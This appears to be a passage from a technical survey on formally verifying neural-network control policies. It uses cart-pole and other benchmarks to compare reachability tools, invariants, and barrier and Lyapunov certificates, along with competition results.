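H = the minimum over d and e of ∇V · f(s, π(s + e), d)

For a simple controller, they can find this minimum exactly. For a neural network, they use α,β-CROWN to bound its output over all permitted errors, then assume the worst control within those bounds. This assumption can only lower the value, so apart from numerical errors from the grid, the method may classify safe states as unsafe but won't classify unsafe states as safe.

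The first case is an aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline. A network estimates its position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula turns these estimates into steering commands. The grid has 101 points on each of three axes and extends 11 metres to either side of the centreline, just past the failure limit. Each calculation covered 20 seconds of taxiing and took at most two seconds. The chosen starting state was safe for error bounds that contained up to 99.68% of the errors measured on test images. It was unsafe at 99.7%, though other settings of the steering formula remained safe.

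The second case is a rover that navigates around obstacles in the dark. Its error grows until it turns on its headlights. Its neural policy imitates a planning program. Bounding the policy took 30 minutes, and computing the value function then took about 20 seconds. Lin and colleagues also tested the planning program with 10,000 random runs from each grid state. These runs missed many unsafe states that the grid calculation found, including some for which the calculation produced a concrete collision.

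The grid method was compared with NNV 2.0, a tool that represents reachable states by geometric shapes, on a simpler rover problem with one obstacle. NNV's reachable tubes were 1.9 times as large as the grid method's for a horizon of half a second and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while the grid method took under half a minute on a graphics processor. In these runs, NNV replaced its sets with a single box at every step. A more precise setting reduced the ratio at one second from 2.4 to 2.0 but became impractical for longer horizons. The grid method's solver does not round outward, so some of the difference in size may come from unsafe states that the grid missed rather than from greater precision.

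## Following the reachable set forward for a fixed number of steps

Set propagation starts from the initial set and computes one enclosing shape for each step up to the horizon, whereas a grid covers the whole search domain, including large parts that the closed loop never visits. At every step, the verifier bounds the policy's actions over the current shape, applies the physics, and encloses the results in a new shape. Computation time no longer grows like 100^n with the number of variables n, so some tools handle systems with twelve variables. But any overestimate in one shape carries over into the next.

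### One cart-pole step with intervals

The simplest shape is a box, such as cart-pole's default initial set, where all four variables are within ±0.05. The two-neuron policy from earlier pushes right when 2θ + ω is at least zero. In this box, 2θ + ω runs from −0.15 to 0.15, so the policy can push either way.

For a push to the right, interval arithmetic gives these ranges, rounded outward:

- sin θ lies between −0.05 and 0.05, and cos θ between 0.9987 and 1.
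- b is 9.091, with almost no variation.
- The numerator of the pole's angular acceleration α, 9.8 sin θ − b cos θ, lies between −9.581 and −8.589.
- The denominator lies between 0.6212 and 0.6214.
- α therefore lies between −15.43 and −13.82 rad/s².

The new angular velocity is ω + 0.02α, which lies between −0.359 and −0.226. The other variables follow in the same way, and a push to the left gives the mirror image:

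| | After a push right | After a push left | Box around both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart position (m) | ±0.051 | ±0.051 | ±0.051 |
| Cart velocity (m/s) | 0.144 to 0.246 | −0.246 to −0.144 | ±0.246 |
| Pole angle (rad) | ±0.051 | ±0.051 | ±0.051 |
| Pole angular velocity (rad/s) | −0.359 to −0.226 | 0.226 to 0.359 | ±0.359 |

The arithmetic for each push is nearly exact, since the true minimum angular velocity after a push right is −0.358. Almost all the loss of precision comes from the last column. On a plot of cart velocity against angular velocity, the two real pieces fill only about 8% of the enclosing rectangle. The rest of the rectangle includes states in which the cart and pole both move right, which no single push produces.

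### How the error grows

Suppose the verifier keeps only the enclosing box. It always contains states on both sides of the line 2θ + ω = 0, so the verifier has to allow both pushes again at every step:

| Step | Angular velocity up to (rad/s) | Pole angle up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 2.9° |
| 1 | 0.36 | 2.9° |
| 2 | 0.67 | 3.3° |
| 4 | 1.3 | 5.2° |
| 6 | 1.9 | 8.5° |
| 7 | 2.3 | 10.8° |
| 8 | 2.6 | 13.4° |

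By step 8, the box includes states in which the pole has fallen, because it allows for a push in the wrong direction at every step. This is a spurious counterexample, since the pole stays within 4 degrees of vertical during these steps under the actual policy.

Keeping the two pieces separate tightens the bounds immediately. After a push right, 2θ + ω is at most 2 × 0.051 − 0.226 = −0.124, so the next push must be to the left. That push brings the angular velocity back to within ±0.083, compared with ±0.67 for the single box. Both pushes are then possible again, so the number of pieces keeps growing unless the verifier merges some of them.

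Boxes also lose information when the policy never switches. Suppose a motor cancels half of the pole's angular velocity at each step, so that the next value is ω − 0.5ω. If ω lies within ±0.1, the next value lies within ±0.05. But suppose a verifier computes the motor's action separately, as it does for a neural network. Interval arithmetic doesn't record that the action always opposes the motion, so the verifier adds the action's range of ±0.05 to ±0.1 and gets ±0.15. After ten steps, the computed range is ±5.8, while the real one is ±0.0001.

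Rotation causes a similar loss. If the dynamics turn a square by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide. Eight such turns bring the square back to its original position, but if the analysis replaces the set with its upright box after every turn, the final box is 16 times as wide as the square. This is called the wrapping effect.

### Sets that keep more information

A zonotope consists of a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, called generators, each multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1. Each factor represents one source of uncertainty. In the motor example, ω = 0.1α₁ and the action is −0.05α₁. Because both share the same factor, their sum is exactly 0.05α₁. A neural network adds some approximation error, which is represented by a new factor. The sum might then be 0.05α₁ + 0.002α₂, which stays within ±0.052. Rotating a zonotope only rotates its centre and generators,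 so there is no wrapping effect. However, the number of generators grows with every step, so tools have to merge small ones from time to time, which makes the set larger.

Zonotopes have flat sides, so they can't exactly represent the curved sets that nonlinear dynamics produce. A polynomial zonotope also allows powers and products of the factors. For example, the pair (α₁, α₁²) traces a parabola exactly, which an ordinary zonotope can only enclose.

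A star set also has a centre and generators, but linear inequalities can restrict its factors. This suits ReLU networks and policies that switch. With θ = 0.05α₁ and ω = 0.05α₂, the two-neuron policy pushes right exactly when 2α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0. A star set can keep that condition in the next step. The lowest angular velocity after a push right is then about −0.335 instead of −0.359, because the policy pushes left in the states that would have given the lower value.

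A Taylor model writes each variable as a polynomial in the starting values, plus an interval for the error. For a push right from the initial box,

new ω = −0.2927 + ω + 0.3155θ, with an error of at most 0.0005

Higher-degree terms would shrink the error. Linear bounds are a related method that needs less computation. They place each variable between two linear functions of the starting values, possibly with different slopes, instead of using one polynomial and an error. This extends the straight-line method for bounding a network to cover the physics.

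In *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) trace the use of zonotopes to Girard's work on linear systems and the use of Taylor models to Berz and Makino.

None of these sets handles cart-pole's two fixed pushes well unless the verifier also splits the set. The force jumps from −10 to 10 newtons where the policy switches, so any pair of linear bounds that covers both sides must be at least 20 newtons apart at the jump. A policy whose force varies smoothly with the state is much easier to enclose.

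### One step at a time or the whole horizon

Akinwande and colleagues distinguish two ways of using linear bounds. Concrete reachability computes a box for step 1, uses that box as the input for step 2, and so on. Each step is a small problem, but every new box discards the relations between variables and between steps. Symbolic reachability treats the whole run as one calculation and expresses the state at step t in terms of the starting state and the disturbances, so effects at different steps can cancel.

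The symbolic method still needs the concrete one, whose boxes supply the ranges for its straight-line approximations. Very loose boxes make these approximations loose too. The symbolic problem also grows with the horizon because every step adds a copy of the policy. For Bacci and Parker's cart-pole network, the copies for 500 steps would contain 96,000 ReLUs in total. The usual compromise is to take concrete steps by default and use symbolic bounds where the check fails.

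### The time between samples

Gymnasium's cart-pole has no states between steps, so a proof about each step covers the whole simulated run. A physical cart moves continuously, so it could leave the track and return between two measurements. At cart-pole's accelerations and a 0.02-second step, such an excursion would be at most half a millimetre. This limit grows with the square of the time step, so with a one-second step the excursion could exceed a metre.

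Xie and Alanwar write that a discrete-time proof would need two additions to cover continuous motion. The first is a bound on the difference between the simulated step and the true motion at each sampling time, and the second is a set that encloses all the states between samples. Tools for continuous time compute both, which takes extra work and makes the sets larger.

### From short horizons to a yearly competition

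*Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues, 2015) was an early attempt to verify a learned cart-pole controller, and even short horizons proved hard. It used bounded model checking, which expresses "the system fails within k steps" as a formula and uses a solver to check whether any starting state satisfies it. The solver, iSAT3, narrows intervals for the variables until it finds a possible solution or rules all of them out.

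Scheibler and colleagues' simulator divided each 20-millisecond step into ten smaller integration steps, which took more than 400 constraints to write out. The solver spent much of its time recomputing intermediate values in an unhelpful order. They therefore added special operations that treated the network and the physics as single blocks, leaving only five important variables per step: the four state variables and the force. This saved much memory and time, but they could still analyse only rather short horizons.

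Since 2019, the ARCH-COMP competition has run tools for this problem on shared benchmarks. The 2026 report by Sasaki and colleagues, published in July, covers four tools and 12 benchmarks, some with several variants, for a total of 23 instances:

| Tool | How it represents sets | Verified | Falsified | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | polynomial zonotopes | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | linear bounds for the network, Taylor models for the physics | 14 | 7 | 1 |
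| JuliaReach | zonotopes for the network, Taylor models for the physics | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | intervals and polytopes | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Some tools did not attempt every instance. Eight of the 23 instances are versions of the VerticalCAS collision avoidance system, for which the competition lets a tool assume one particular pilot acceleration at each step. Those results are therefore weaker than Julian and Kochenderfer's proof, which allowed a range of accelerations.

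Most of the remaining instances take a few seconds, but the harder ones separate the tools:

| Instance | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s | 0.1 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | unknown | 67 s | 825 s | no result |
| Quadrotor, 12 variables | 33 s | 3,466 s | unknown | no result |
| Navigation, standard controller | 412 s | 135 s | not verified | no result |
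| Navigation, robust controller | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s | 33 s |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | no result | unknown | no result |
| Cart-pole | 227 s, smaller initial set | unknown | no result | no result |

The cart-pole result covers under 3% (0.4^4) of the specified initial volume, because CORA reduced the initial range of each of the four variables to 40% of its specified width. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from the high frequency of control steps. A ten-second run contains 500 of them, and each adds some error. JuliaReach likewise proved the quadrotor safe only for starting ranges a hundredth of the specified width in six variables, or 10^−12 of the specified volume.

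Sasaki and colleagues describe only the docking and navigation controllers as trained by reinforcement learning. In the docking problem, a spacecraft approaches another and must keep below a speed limit that depends on the distance between them. No tool has solved the full problem. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear speed limit, although CORA's computed set also grew uncontrollably before the end of the 40-second time horizon. JuliaReach could prove the property when it halved the range of starting velocities.

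In the navigation problem, a robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal within six seconds. One controller was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The other was trained on sets, with each update using a whole set of possible states instead of a single state. Both networks are the same size, but CORA verified the set-trained controller 180 times as fast. CROWN-Reach had to divide the initial set into 640 parts for the ordinary controller and only 25 for the set-trained one. The way a policy is trained can therefore matter more than the choice of verifier.

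The results have changed little since 2025. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covers the same number of benchmarks and five tools. One of them, NNV, did not return in 2026, and the other four solved essentially the same instances in both years. JuliaReach became faster. Its time on the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14, and its time on one instance of TORA, in which a rotating weight must steady a cart on a spring, fell from 232 seconds to 66.

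Some tools disagree because they analyze different models. In most of the benchmarks, the network acts at fixed intervals and the system holds each action until the next, but immrax models the network as reacting continuously. Under that assumption, a single pendulum misses its target range, while the other three tools prove that it stays in range with the specified interval of 0.05 seconds. For the attitude control problem, the report's results table marks immrax's answer as falsified, but its text describes the answer as verified.

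### CLIPPER: splitting the run as well as the start

In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues released CLIPPER, a verifier that represents the policy and the physics at every step as parts of one graph. A single calculation can then carry linear bounds through both.

To bound a nonlinear term in the physics, CLIPPER starts from a grid of points with a lower and an upper value at each. It can use any slope for the lower plane, then shifts the plane down until it lies on or below the lower value at every point. It likewise shifts the upper plane up until it lies on or above every upper value. Because the planes are valid for any slope, CLIPPER can adjust the slopes to tighten the final result, as α,β-CROWN does for ReLUs.

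If the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER splits the problem. Earlier tools mostly split the initial set, but CLIPPER can also split the range of a state variable at a later step, or the input range of a neuron, and it estimates which split would improve the bound most. On two benchmarks, with the same number of splits, also splitting at later steps made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only at the start, but took somewhat longer.

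Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 instances from the 2025 competition, which they converted to discrete time. They count 10 as solved, compared with eight for CORA, seven for immrax and four for CROWN-Reach. Four of the 12 specifications are false, however, and for those "solved" only means that the tool computed a reachable set. Of the eight true specifications, CLIPPER proved six and CORA five:

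| True specification | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 0.5 s | 60.4 s |
| TORA | 0.7 s | 2.0 s |
| Attitude control | 3.5 s | not proved |
| Unicycle | 79.1 s | 13.3 s |
| Navigation 1 | 865.1 s | 265.1 s |
| Navigation 2 | 105.5 s | 7.4 s |
| Quadrotor | not proved | not proved |
| Spacecraft docking | not proved | not proved |

CORA is faster on the unicycle and navigation problems, where the vehicle's heading changes. CLIPPER reports a box at every step, so the wrapping effect forces it to split more often, while CORA's polynomial zonotopes can rotate with the reachable set.

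Converting to discrete time also changed some verification results. The single pendulum and two TORA controllers meet their specifications in the continuous-time competition but fail them in the converted version. A large simulation step changes the motion, and a run that passes through a goal between two samples doesn't count as reaching it.

### Working backward from failure

Errors accumulate with the number of steps, so it can help to calculate backward from the unsafe set as well as forward from the initial states. In cart-pole, the pole passes 12 degrees on the next step if θ + 0.02ω > 0.2094. A pole leaning 11 degrees meets this condition if it is falling faster than 0.87 rad/s. If a forward calculation stops one step before the horizon and its last set contains neither states that meet this condition nor unsafe states, the final step is safe too. Going back another step requires the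 policy, because the push then affects the angle.

With disturbances, the direction of approximation depends on the property. To prove that the system avoids failure, the verifier must include every state that may lead to the unsafe set, so it computes an overapproximation. To prove that the system reaches a goal, the verifier must include only states that lead there whatever the disturbance does, so it computes an underapproximation. This second proof succeeds if the forward set lies entirely inside the underapproximation.

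*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines forward and backward analysis in this way. For the larger set, the program starts with a finite search domain and finds the lowest and highest value of each variable among states that can enter the target. It then repeats the calculation on the resulting smaller box, because approximations of the physics are more accurate over a smaller region. On the attitude problem, this made the set about 200 times smaller. For the smaller set, the most successful method samples states, keeps those whose successors all land in the target, fits a box among them and checks the whole box with a forward calculation.

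Most of the work remains forward. For the unicycle, FABRIC covers 47 steps forward and three backward. It divides the forward part into blocks of up to ten steps and computes symbolic bounds within each block. The times for the largest policy in each test were:

| System | Forward only | FABRIC, reach the goal | FABRIC, avoid failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 3.3 s | 16.7 s | 8.9 s |
| Unicycle | 2,928 s | 385 s | 409 s |
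| Attitude control | 7,223 s | 10,659 s | 4,182 s |

A single forward calculation checks both properties, whereas FABRIC needs a separate run for each. FABRIC's two runs together are 3.7 times as fast as forward analysis for the unicycle, but take twice as long for attitude control and about eight times as long for TORA. Backward analysis is therefore worth trying on some hard problems but isn't a general improvement. All of these policies imitate a conventional controller, so the tests don't show how FABRIC performs on policies trained by reinforcement learning.

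### Better polynomials for smooth policies

Many policies use smooth functions such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−z), instead of ReLUs. Tools that work with polynomials usually replace such a function with its Taylor polynomial around the middle of the current range. The polynomial is very accurate near the middle but can be very inaccurate further out. The sigmoid becomes infinite at the imaginary inputs πi and −πi, so its Taylor series around zero converges only for inputs within π of zero. Beyond that, adding terms makes the approximation worse.

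In November 2026, Xie and Alanwar proposed using Chebyshev polynomials, which fit the function over the whole range at once. For the sigmoid between −4 and 4, where its values lie between 0 and 1, a Taylor polynomial of degree 10 is wrong by up to 3.46, while the Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree is wrong by at most 0.00044. The rest of the calculation, including the polynomial zonotopes, stays the same.

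The gain in a closed loop is much smaller. With polynomials of degree 4, the largest initial set the method could handle was 7 to 22% wider for a pendulum and two oscillators, and 25 to 67% wider for TORA with smooth networks. On six safety problems, the change turned two answers from unknown to proven. In both cases, the Taylor version had lost its bounds by step 21 of 100. Monte Carlo runs suggest that all six systems are safe, but one remained unknown with either method.

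For cart-pole, the benefit of the Chebyshev version over the Taylor one would depend on the policy. Xie and Alanwar show that it reduces the width by at most a factor of two for the sines and cosines in cart-pole's physics, because these never become infinite. For raw ReLU layers, it did slightly worse than the Taylor version. The guarantees apply only to discrete steps.

### Policies that see images

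Verification is harder when the policy receives a camera image instead of four numbers. A colour image of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 values, and a small change in the pole's angle changes many of them together. Bounding each pixel separately would allow images that the camera could never produce.

*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) uses the fact that a few state variables determine the whole image. The method divides the image into objects, such as the cart and the pole, and describes how each one moves or rotates as the state changes. It bounds every pixel by linear functions of these movements, combines the objects into one image, and carries the bounds through the policy and the physics to get a box that bounds the next state. It then repeats the process from that box.

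The tests used cart-pole, Pendulum and Acrobot, with policies trained by PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The computed sets remained useful for several steps but grew looser with each one, especially for Acrobot's second link. They were also generally looser for larger images, perhaps partly because each image size required a different policy.

The time to bound one cart-pole image rose from 2.5 seconds at 10 by 10 pixels to 17.3 seconds at 100 by 100. At that rate, bounding the images alone would take about 2.4 hours for a 500-step episode, and the time per image increases as the set of possible states widens. The method also needs an exact model of how each state produces an image, which is available for a simulator but not for a real camera.

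## Proving safety for unlimited time

A proof of safety for 500 steps does not show that step 501 is safe. If a policy keeps the pole upright but lets the cart drift at 0.235 m/s, the cart is 2.35 metres from the centre at step 500 and past the limit by step 511.

An invariant closes the gap. It is a set S of states that meets three conditions:

- S contains every initial state.
- From every state in S, the next state is also in S.
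- S contains no unsafe state.

The loop starts in S, so it is in S after one step and, by the same reasoning, after every later step. If there are disturbances, S must contain every next state they can cause.

The set of all safe states rarely works as S. A pole that leans 11.9 degrees and is falling fast is still safe, but one step later it is not. An ordinary box around the upright position fails too. If it allows angles up to a and angular velocities up to b, it contains a pole at angle a that is still falling outward at speed b. One step later the angle is a + 0.02b, which is outside the box whatever the policy does. At its largest angles, an invariant can contain only poles that have stopped or are swinging back, so it needs a more complicated shape, or several simple shapes joined together.

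### Following the sets until they repeat

The 2021 method of Bacci and colleagues builds an invariant from the reachable sets themselves. It starts from the initial set X(0) and computes X(1), which contains every state the loop can enter one step later, then X(2), and so on. After each step, the program makes two checks:

- If the new set touches the unsafe set, the program stops with the answer "unknown".
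- If the new set X(k) lies entirely inside the union of X(0) to X(k−1), the program stops with the answer "safe".

The second check is enough because that union is an invariant. Every state in X(0) leads into X(1), every state in X(1) leads into X(2), and so on up to X(k−1), which leads into X(k). Since every state in X(k) is already in an earlier set, no state in the union leads out of it.

Whether this ever happens depends on the shapes that enclose the sets. Loose shapes soon touch the unsafe set. Shapes that record too much detail may never repeat. Bacci and colleagues therefore let the user choose which details to keep, by means of template polyhedra. The user fixes a list of directions, each of which is a weighted sum of the state variables. For each direction δ, the program finds the largest value ρ(δ) that δ·x takes in the set. The template polyhedron is then

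all states x with δ·x ≤ ρ(δ) for every direction δ in the list

A box is the special case in which each direction is a single variable, with a plus or minus sign. An octagon adds the sums and differences of pairs of variables.

At each step, the program pairs each current polyhedron with each action. It restricts the polyhedron to the states where the network chooses that action, applies the physics, and uses a mixed-integer program to find the largest value in each direction. The result is a union of polyhedra, so the states after a push left stay separate from those after a push right.

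### Why cruise control needs a special template

In the cruise control task, a lead car drives at a constant 28 m/s and the policy makes the car behind it speed up or slow down at 1 m/s². The unsafe set contains every state in which the gap between the cars is zero or less.

A box stores a separate range for each car's position, so it doesn't record the gap between them. Suppose the gap is always exactly 10 metres and the lead car is anywhere from 100 to 120 metres down the road. The car behind is then between 90 and 110 metres. The box includes a lead car at 100 metres and a follower at 110, which is a crash, even though the gap is always 10 metres.

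Octagons bound the gap, because the difference between the two positions is one of their directions, but they also bound each position separately. The lead car moves 2.8 metres in every 0.1-second step, so the position bounds keep changing and the sets never repeat, even if the gap has settled.

The template that worked has directions that bound the gap, the difference between the two speeds, the lead car's speed and the follower's acceleration, each from above and below. It has no directions for either car's position on the road, so the sets can repeat.

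Bacci and colleagues trained the policies with PPO and gave each proof 300 seconds. The averages below cover only the successful proofs:

| Task | Template | Policies proved safe | Steps until the sets repeat | Polyhedra in the result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | boxes | 11 of 11 | 237 | 477 | 40 s |
| Bouncing ball | octagons | 11 of 11 | 203 | 411 | 47 s |
| Cruise control, exact readings | custom | 20 of 22 | 467 | 610 | 171 s |
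| Cruise control, noisy readings | custom | 5 of 22 | 226 | 337 | 124 s |
| Cart-pole, 0.02 s steps | custom | 3 of 6 | 100 | 125 | 174 s |
| Cart-pole, 0.001 s steps | custom | 4 of 6 | 27 | 18 | 67 s |

The noise in the fourth row is an error of up to 0.05 in the observed gap and speed. Bacci and colleagues conclude that only a small fraction of the policies stay safe with this noise. This conclusion is stronger than the result supports, because noise also makes the computed sets larger, and a proof may be missing only because the analysis timed out or produced a spurious counterexample.

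The cruise control numbers in the paper can't all be right. The follower starts at 36 m/s, which is 8 m/s faster than the lead car. Braking at 1 m/s², it closes 32 metres of the gap before it matches the lead car's speed. The printed starting positions allow a gap of only 30 metres, from which every policy would crash. The experiments presumably used slightly different values.

### What the cart-pole proof covers

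For cart-pole, boxes and octagons over all the variables failed for every policy. The custom template is an octagon over only the pole's angle θ and angular velocity ω, with directions θ, ω, θ + ω, θ − ω and their negatives. The initial set is Gym's usual one.

The six policies came from three reward functions and two time steps, and Bacci and colleagues checked each one at both time steps. At Gym's default time step of 0.02 seconds, they proved three safe. The sets repeated after 100 steps on average, or two seconds of simulated time, so a proof for unlimited time can need fewer steps than a proof for one 500-step episode.

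With steps of 0.001 seconds, they proved four of the six, and the sets repeated after only 27 steps, probably because each push has a smaller effect. At 0.02 seconds, one push changes the angular velocity by about 0.29 rad/s, nearly three times the full width of the initial range, so the set jumps to a new place at every step. At 0.001 seconds, the change is about 0.015 rad/s, and successive sets overlap heavily. The fourth proof doesn't apply to the standard environment, because a policy that can reverse its push 1,000 times a second forms a different closed loop.

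These proofs show that the pole never leans more than 12 degrees, but they omit Gym's other failure condition, which is the cart moving more than 2.4 metres from the centre. Bacci and colleagues removed that limit, so a policy with one of these proofs could still fail a Gym episode by rolling the cart off the track, like the drifting policy at the start of this section. Ruling that out would require a template that includes the cart's position and velocity, and a policy that returns the cart towards the centre.

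Leaving the cart out of the template also leaves its position and velocity unbounded. According to the paper, the policy observes all four variables, so unless the network ignores the cart completely, the neurons' values are unbounded too. No finite constant M in the mixed-integer program is then large enough, so the program leaves out some states. Strictly speaking, the proof seems to cover only cart positions and velocities that keep the neurons' values below M.

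Unlike tools that follow a loop for a fixed number of steps, this method requires the user to supply a good template. In cruise control, for example, someone has to know that the gap between the cars matters, rather than their positions on the road.

Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, verified neural network controllers for unlimited time before Bacci and colleagues described their own method as the first to do so, though for a narrower class of dynamical systems. They treat the physics as a linear model plus a bounded error, and allow a bounded perturbation at every step. They then look for a range of observations and a range of actions that meet two conditions. They use a network verifier to show that observations in the first range always produce actions in the second, and a calculation on the linear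 model to show that those actions, together with any permitted perturbation, keep the observations in their range. If both start in range, they therefore stay there forever. On a cart-pole problem, the result was five times better than with a traditional method that uses only a limit on how much the network can amplify a change in its input.

### Policies with memory

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) covers policies that are recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. The memory affects future actions, so an invariant has to contain pairs of a physical state and a memory state. The paper states the claims to be checked in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". It proves that no algorithm can settle every such claim over unlimited time, so its methods may return "unknown".

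To prove an "always" claim, the program searches for an invariant in two ways. It searches for a minimal invariant by starting from the initial states and adding successors until no new states appear, as in the 2021 method. It searches for a maximal invariant by starting from all possible states and repeatedly applying the closed loop to the whole set. This set shrinks if the policy pulls every state toward the centre. Once the set contains only states that meet the requirement, the program needs to check only the few steps before that point.

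The cart-pole claim is that the cart always stays within one metre of the centre and the pole within a given angle. It therefore includes the cart's position, which the 2021 proofs leave out. The study tried angle limits of 4.5, 6, 9 and 18 degrees on three policies:

- It proved that a policy with two recurrent layers of 16 neurons keeps the pole balanced indefinitely. Each check took less than 12 seconds.
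- It refuted a policy with one layer of 16 neurons at every angle limit, in less than three seconds each.
- A policy with one layer of 32 neurons was much harder. Two of its four checks reached the limit of 10,000 seconds.

The proof is for a piecewise-linear approximation of the dynamics, and it applies to the original equations only if the calculation also accounts for the approximation error.

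The refutation at 18 degrees is odd because the search covered at most nine steps and the episodes start with the pole vertical and the cart at the centre. Under Gymnasium's equations, nine pushes in the same direction tilt a pole that starts at rest by only about 12 degrees. The counterexample must therefore start with the cart or pole already moving, or use physics that differs from Gymnasium's.

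An "eventually" claim, such as "the pendulum eventually swings upright", needs a different kind of evidence. To refute it, the program looks for a lasso, which is a run that returns to an earlier state without having reached the goal and can therefore repeat the same loop forever. The search must use exact sets, because an over-approximation could appear to return to an earlier state when no real run does.

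### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

A different way to prove invariance is to describe the set by a function and check a condition on single steps. A barrier function h gives each state a number. Write s⁺ for the state that follows s under the policy. The function has to satisfy

h(s) < 0 for every unsafe state

h(s) ≥ 0 for every initial state

h(s⁺) ≥ (1 − α) h(s) whenever h(s) ≥ 0

where α is a constant above 0 and no greater than 1. The last condition keeps h from becoming negative, so the states with h ≥ 0 form an invariant. A smaller α is stricter, since it limits how fast h may fall.

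The cart's stopping distance gives an example, if we ignore the pole for a moment. The obvious candidate is the distance to the right end of the track, h = 2.4 − x. It fails, because a cart at 2.39 metres moving right at 3 m/s has a positive h but is past the end one step later. Subtracting the stopping distance works much better:

h = 2.4 − x − v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed to the right and a is the maximum braking deceleration. The cart at 2.39 metres now has an h of about −0.5, so it is outside the invariant. If the policy brakes fully whenever h is near zero, h stays constant in continuous time because the remaining distance and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate. With steps of 0.02 seconds, however, h falls by about two millimetres per step, which breaks the proof. Subtracting a further 0.01v from h repairs it.

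A Lyapunov function V proves more. It is zero at a target state and positive everywhere else, and it has to shrink at every step:

V(s⁺) ≤ (1 − κ) V(s)

for some κ between 0 and 1. The loop can then never leave a region of the form V < ρ, and it also converges to the target. For the motor that halves the pole's angular velocity at every step, V = ω² works with κ = 0.75.

In standard cart-pole, no Lyapunov function can prove that the pole settles upright at rest, because the policy must push at every step and any push sets a resting pole moving. A barrier function works better, as does a Lyapunov argument that the pole enters a small region around the upright resting position and stays there.

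### Checking a certificate over a box

The tutorial by Li and colleagues explains how to check these certificates with α,β-CROWN. The program treats the policy, the physics and the certificate as one function and bounds it over boxes. An invariant such as V < ρ usually has a curved edge, so the user surrounds it with a box B. Requiring V to shrink everywhere in B would be too strict, because a valid certificate may well fail in the corners. The condition to check is instead

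V(s) ≥ ρ, or both V(s⁺) ≤ (1 − κ) V(s) and s⁺ is in B

for every state s in B. States outside the curved region satisfy the first part and drop out. The requirement that s⁺ is in B prevents the loop from jumping out of the box into states where nobody has checked V.

The verifier checks this condition by branch and bound. Close to the target, V and the change in V are both almost zero, so a tiny error in the bounds can make the check fail. For systems in continuous time, the tutorial therefore leaves a small region V < c₁ around the target out of the check. It proves that every run from the larger region V ≤ c₂ enters this small region in finite time and stays there. It also requires the motion to point inward wherever the larger region touches the side of the box.

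The argument needs only a small change to handle bounded disturbances. Suppose a disturbance can add at most ν to V in one step. If V ≤ ρ now, then V is at most (1 − κ)ρ + ν after the next step, which is no more than ρ if ν ≤ κρ. For example, if V shrinks by a tenth at each step without disturbances, the system stays in the region as long as disturbances add no more than a tenth of ρ to V per step.

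Errors don't build up in these checks because each one covers a single step. But the check needs a suitable function before it can start, and the condition must hold throughout the invariant, including in states the loop never reaches from the initial set. Li and colleagues describe two ways to train a policy and a certificate together. One searches for states that violate the condition and adds them to the training data. The other, certified training, adjusts the networks to improve the verifier's bounds. For a two-dimensional quadrotor, certified training produced a model five times faster to verify.

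### Value functions as barriers

The value function learned in reinforcement learning might serve as a barrier. Tan and colleagues consider tasks that give one point for every safe step and end at the first unsafe state. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a state from which the best policy can stay safe forever has a value of 100, while a state from which failure is certain within ten steps has a value of at most 9.6. If every irrecoverable state leads to failure within ten steps, no state has a value between these two numbers. Subtracting any threshold in this gap, such as 50, from the value function gives a function that is positive for recoverable states and negative for all others.

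A learned value function is only approximate, but the gap leaves room for error. Tan and colleagues prove that the learned values still form a control barrier function, with a suitable threshold and α, if they are wrong by less than γ¹⁰/(2(1 − γ)), or about 45 points, at every state. This means that some action keeps the system in the safe region at each step. To verify a particular policy, the condition has to hold for the action that policy takes.

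The theorem requires the error to be small everywhere, which ordinary training does not guarantee. Tan and colleagues trained networks on cart-pole and tested the barrier conditions on random states. A plain network's own policy averaged 493 points out of 500, yet the conditions held in only 48% of the sampled states. When they used this network to override random pushes it rated unsafe, episodes lasted about nine steps on average.

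It helped to restrict the output to the possible range of 0 to 100 and to train the network to give zero in unsafe states as well. With both changes, the conditions held in nearly all sampled states, but the network classed a smaller region as safe. Some episodes failed even with the best network. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that sampling gives only statistical evidence. A proof would require the box check from the previous section, which uses the equations of the physics, and their training method does not require those equations.

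### Reusing a proof about permitted actions

Engineers have sometimes already proved which actions are safe in each state. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, by Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, presents VerSAILLE, a method that builds on such proofs. It starts from a control envelope, a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state. In cruise control, for example, full braking is always permitted, while any other acceleration requires enough room to brake later. A person uses a theorem prover to construct a proof, which includes an invariant, that every controller that obeys the envelope is safe forever in continuous time.

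The verifier must still check whether the network chooses a permitted action in every state of the invariant. If it does, the proof applies to the network too. This check considers each decision separately, so the verifier does not have to model the system's dynamics or compute reachable sets that grow over time.

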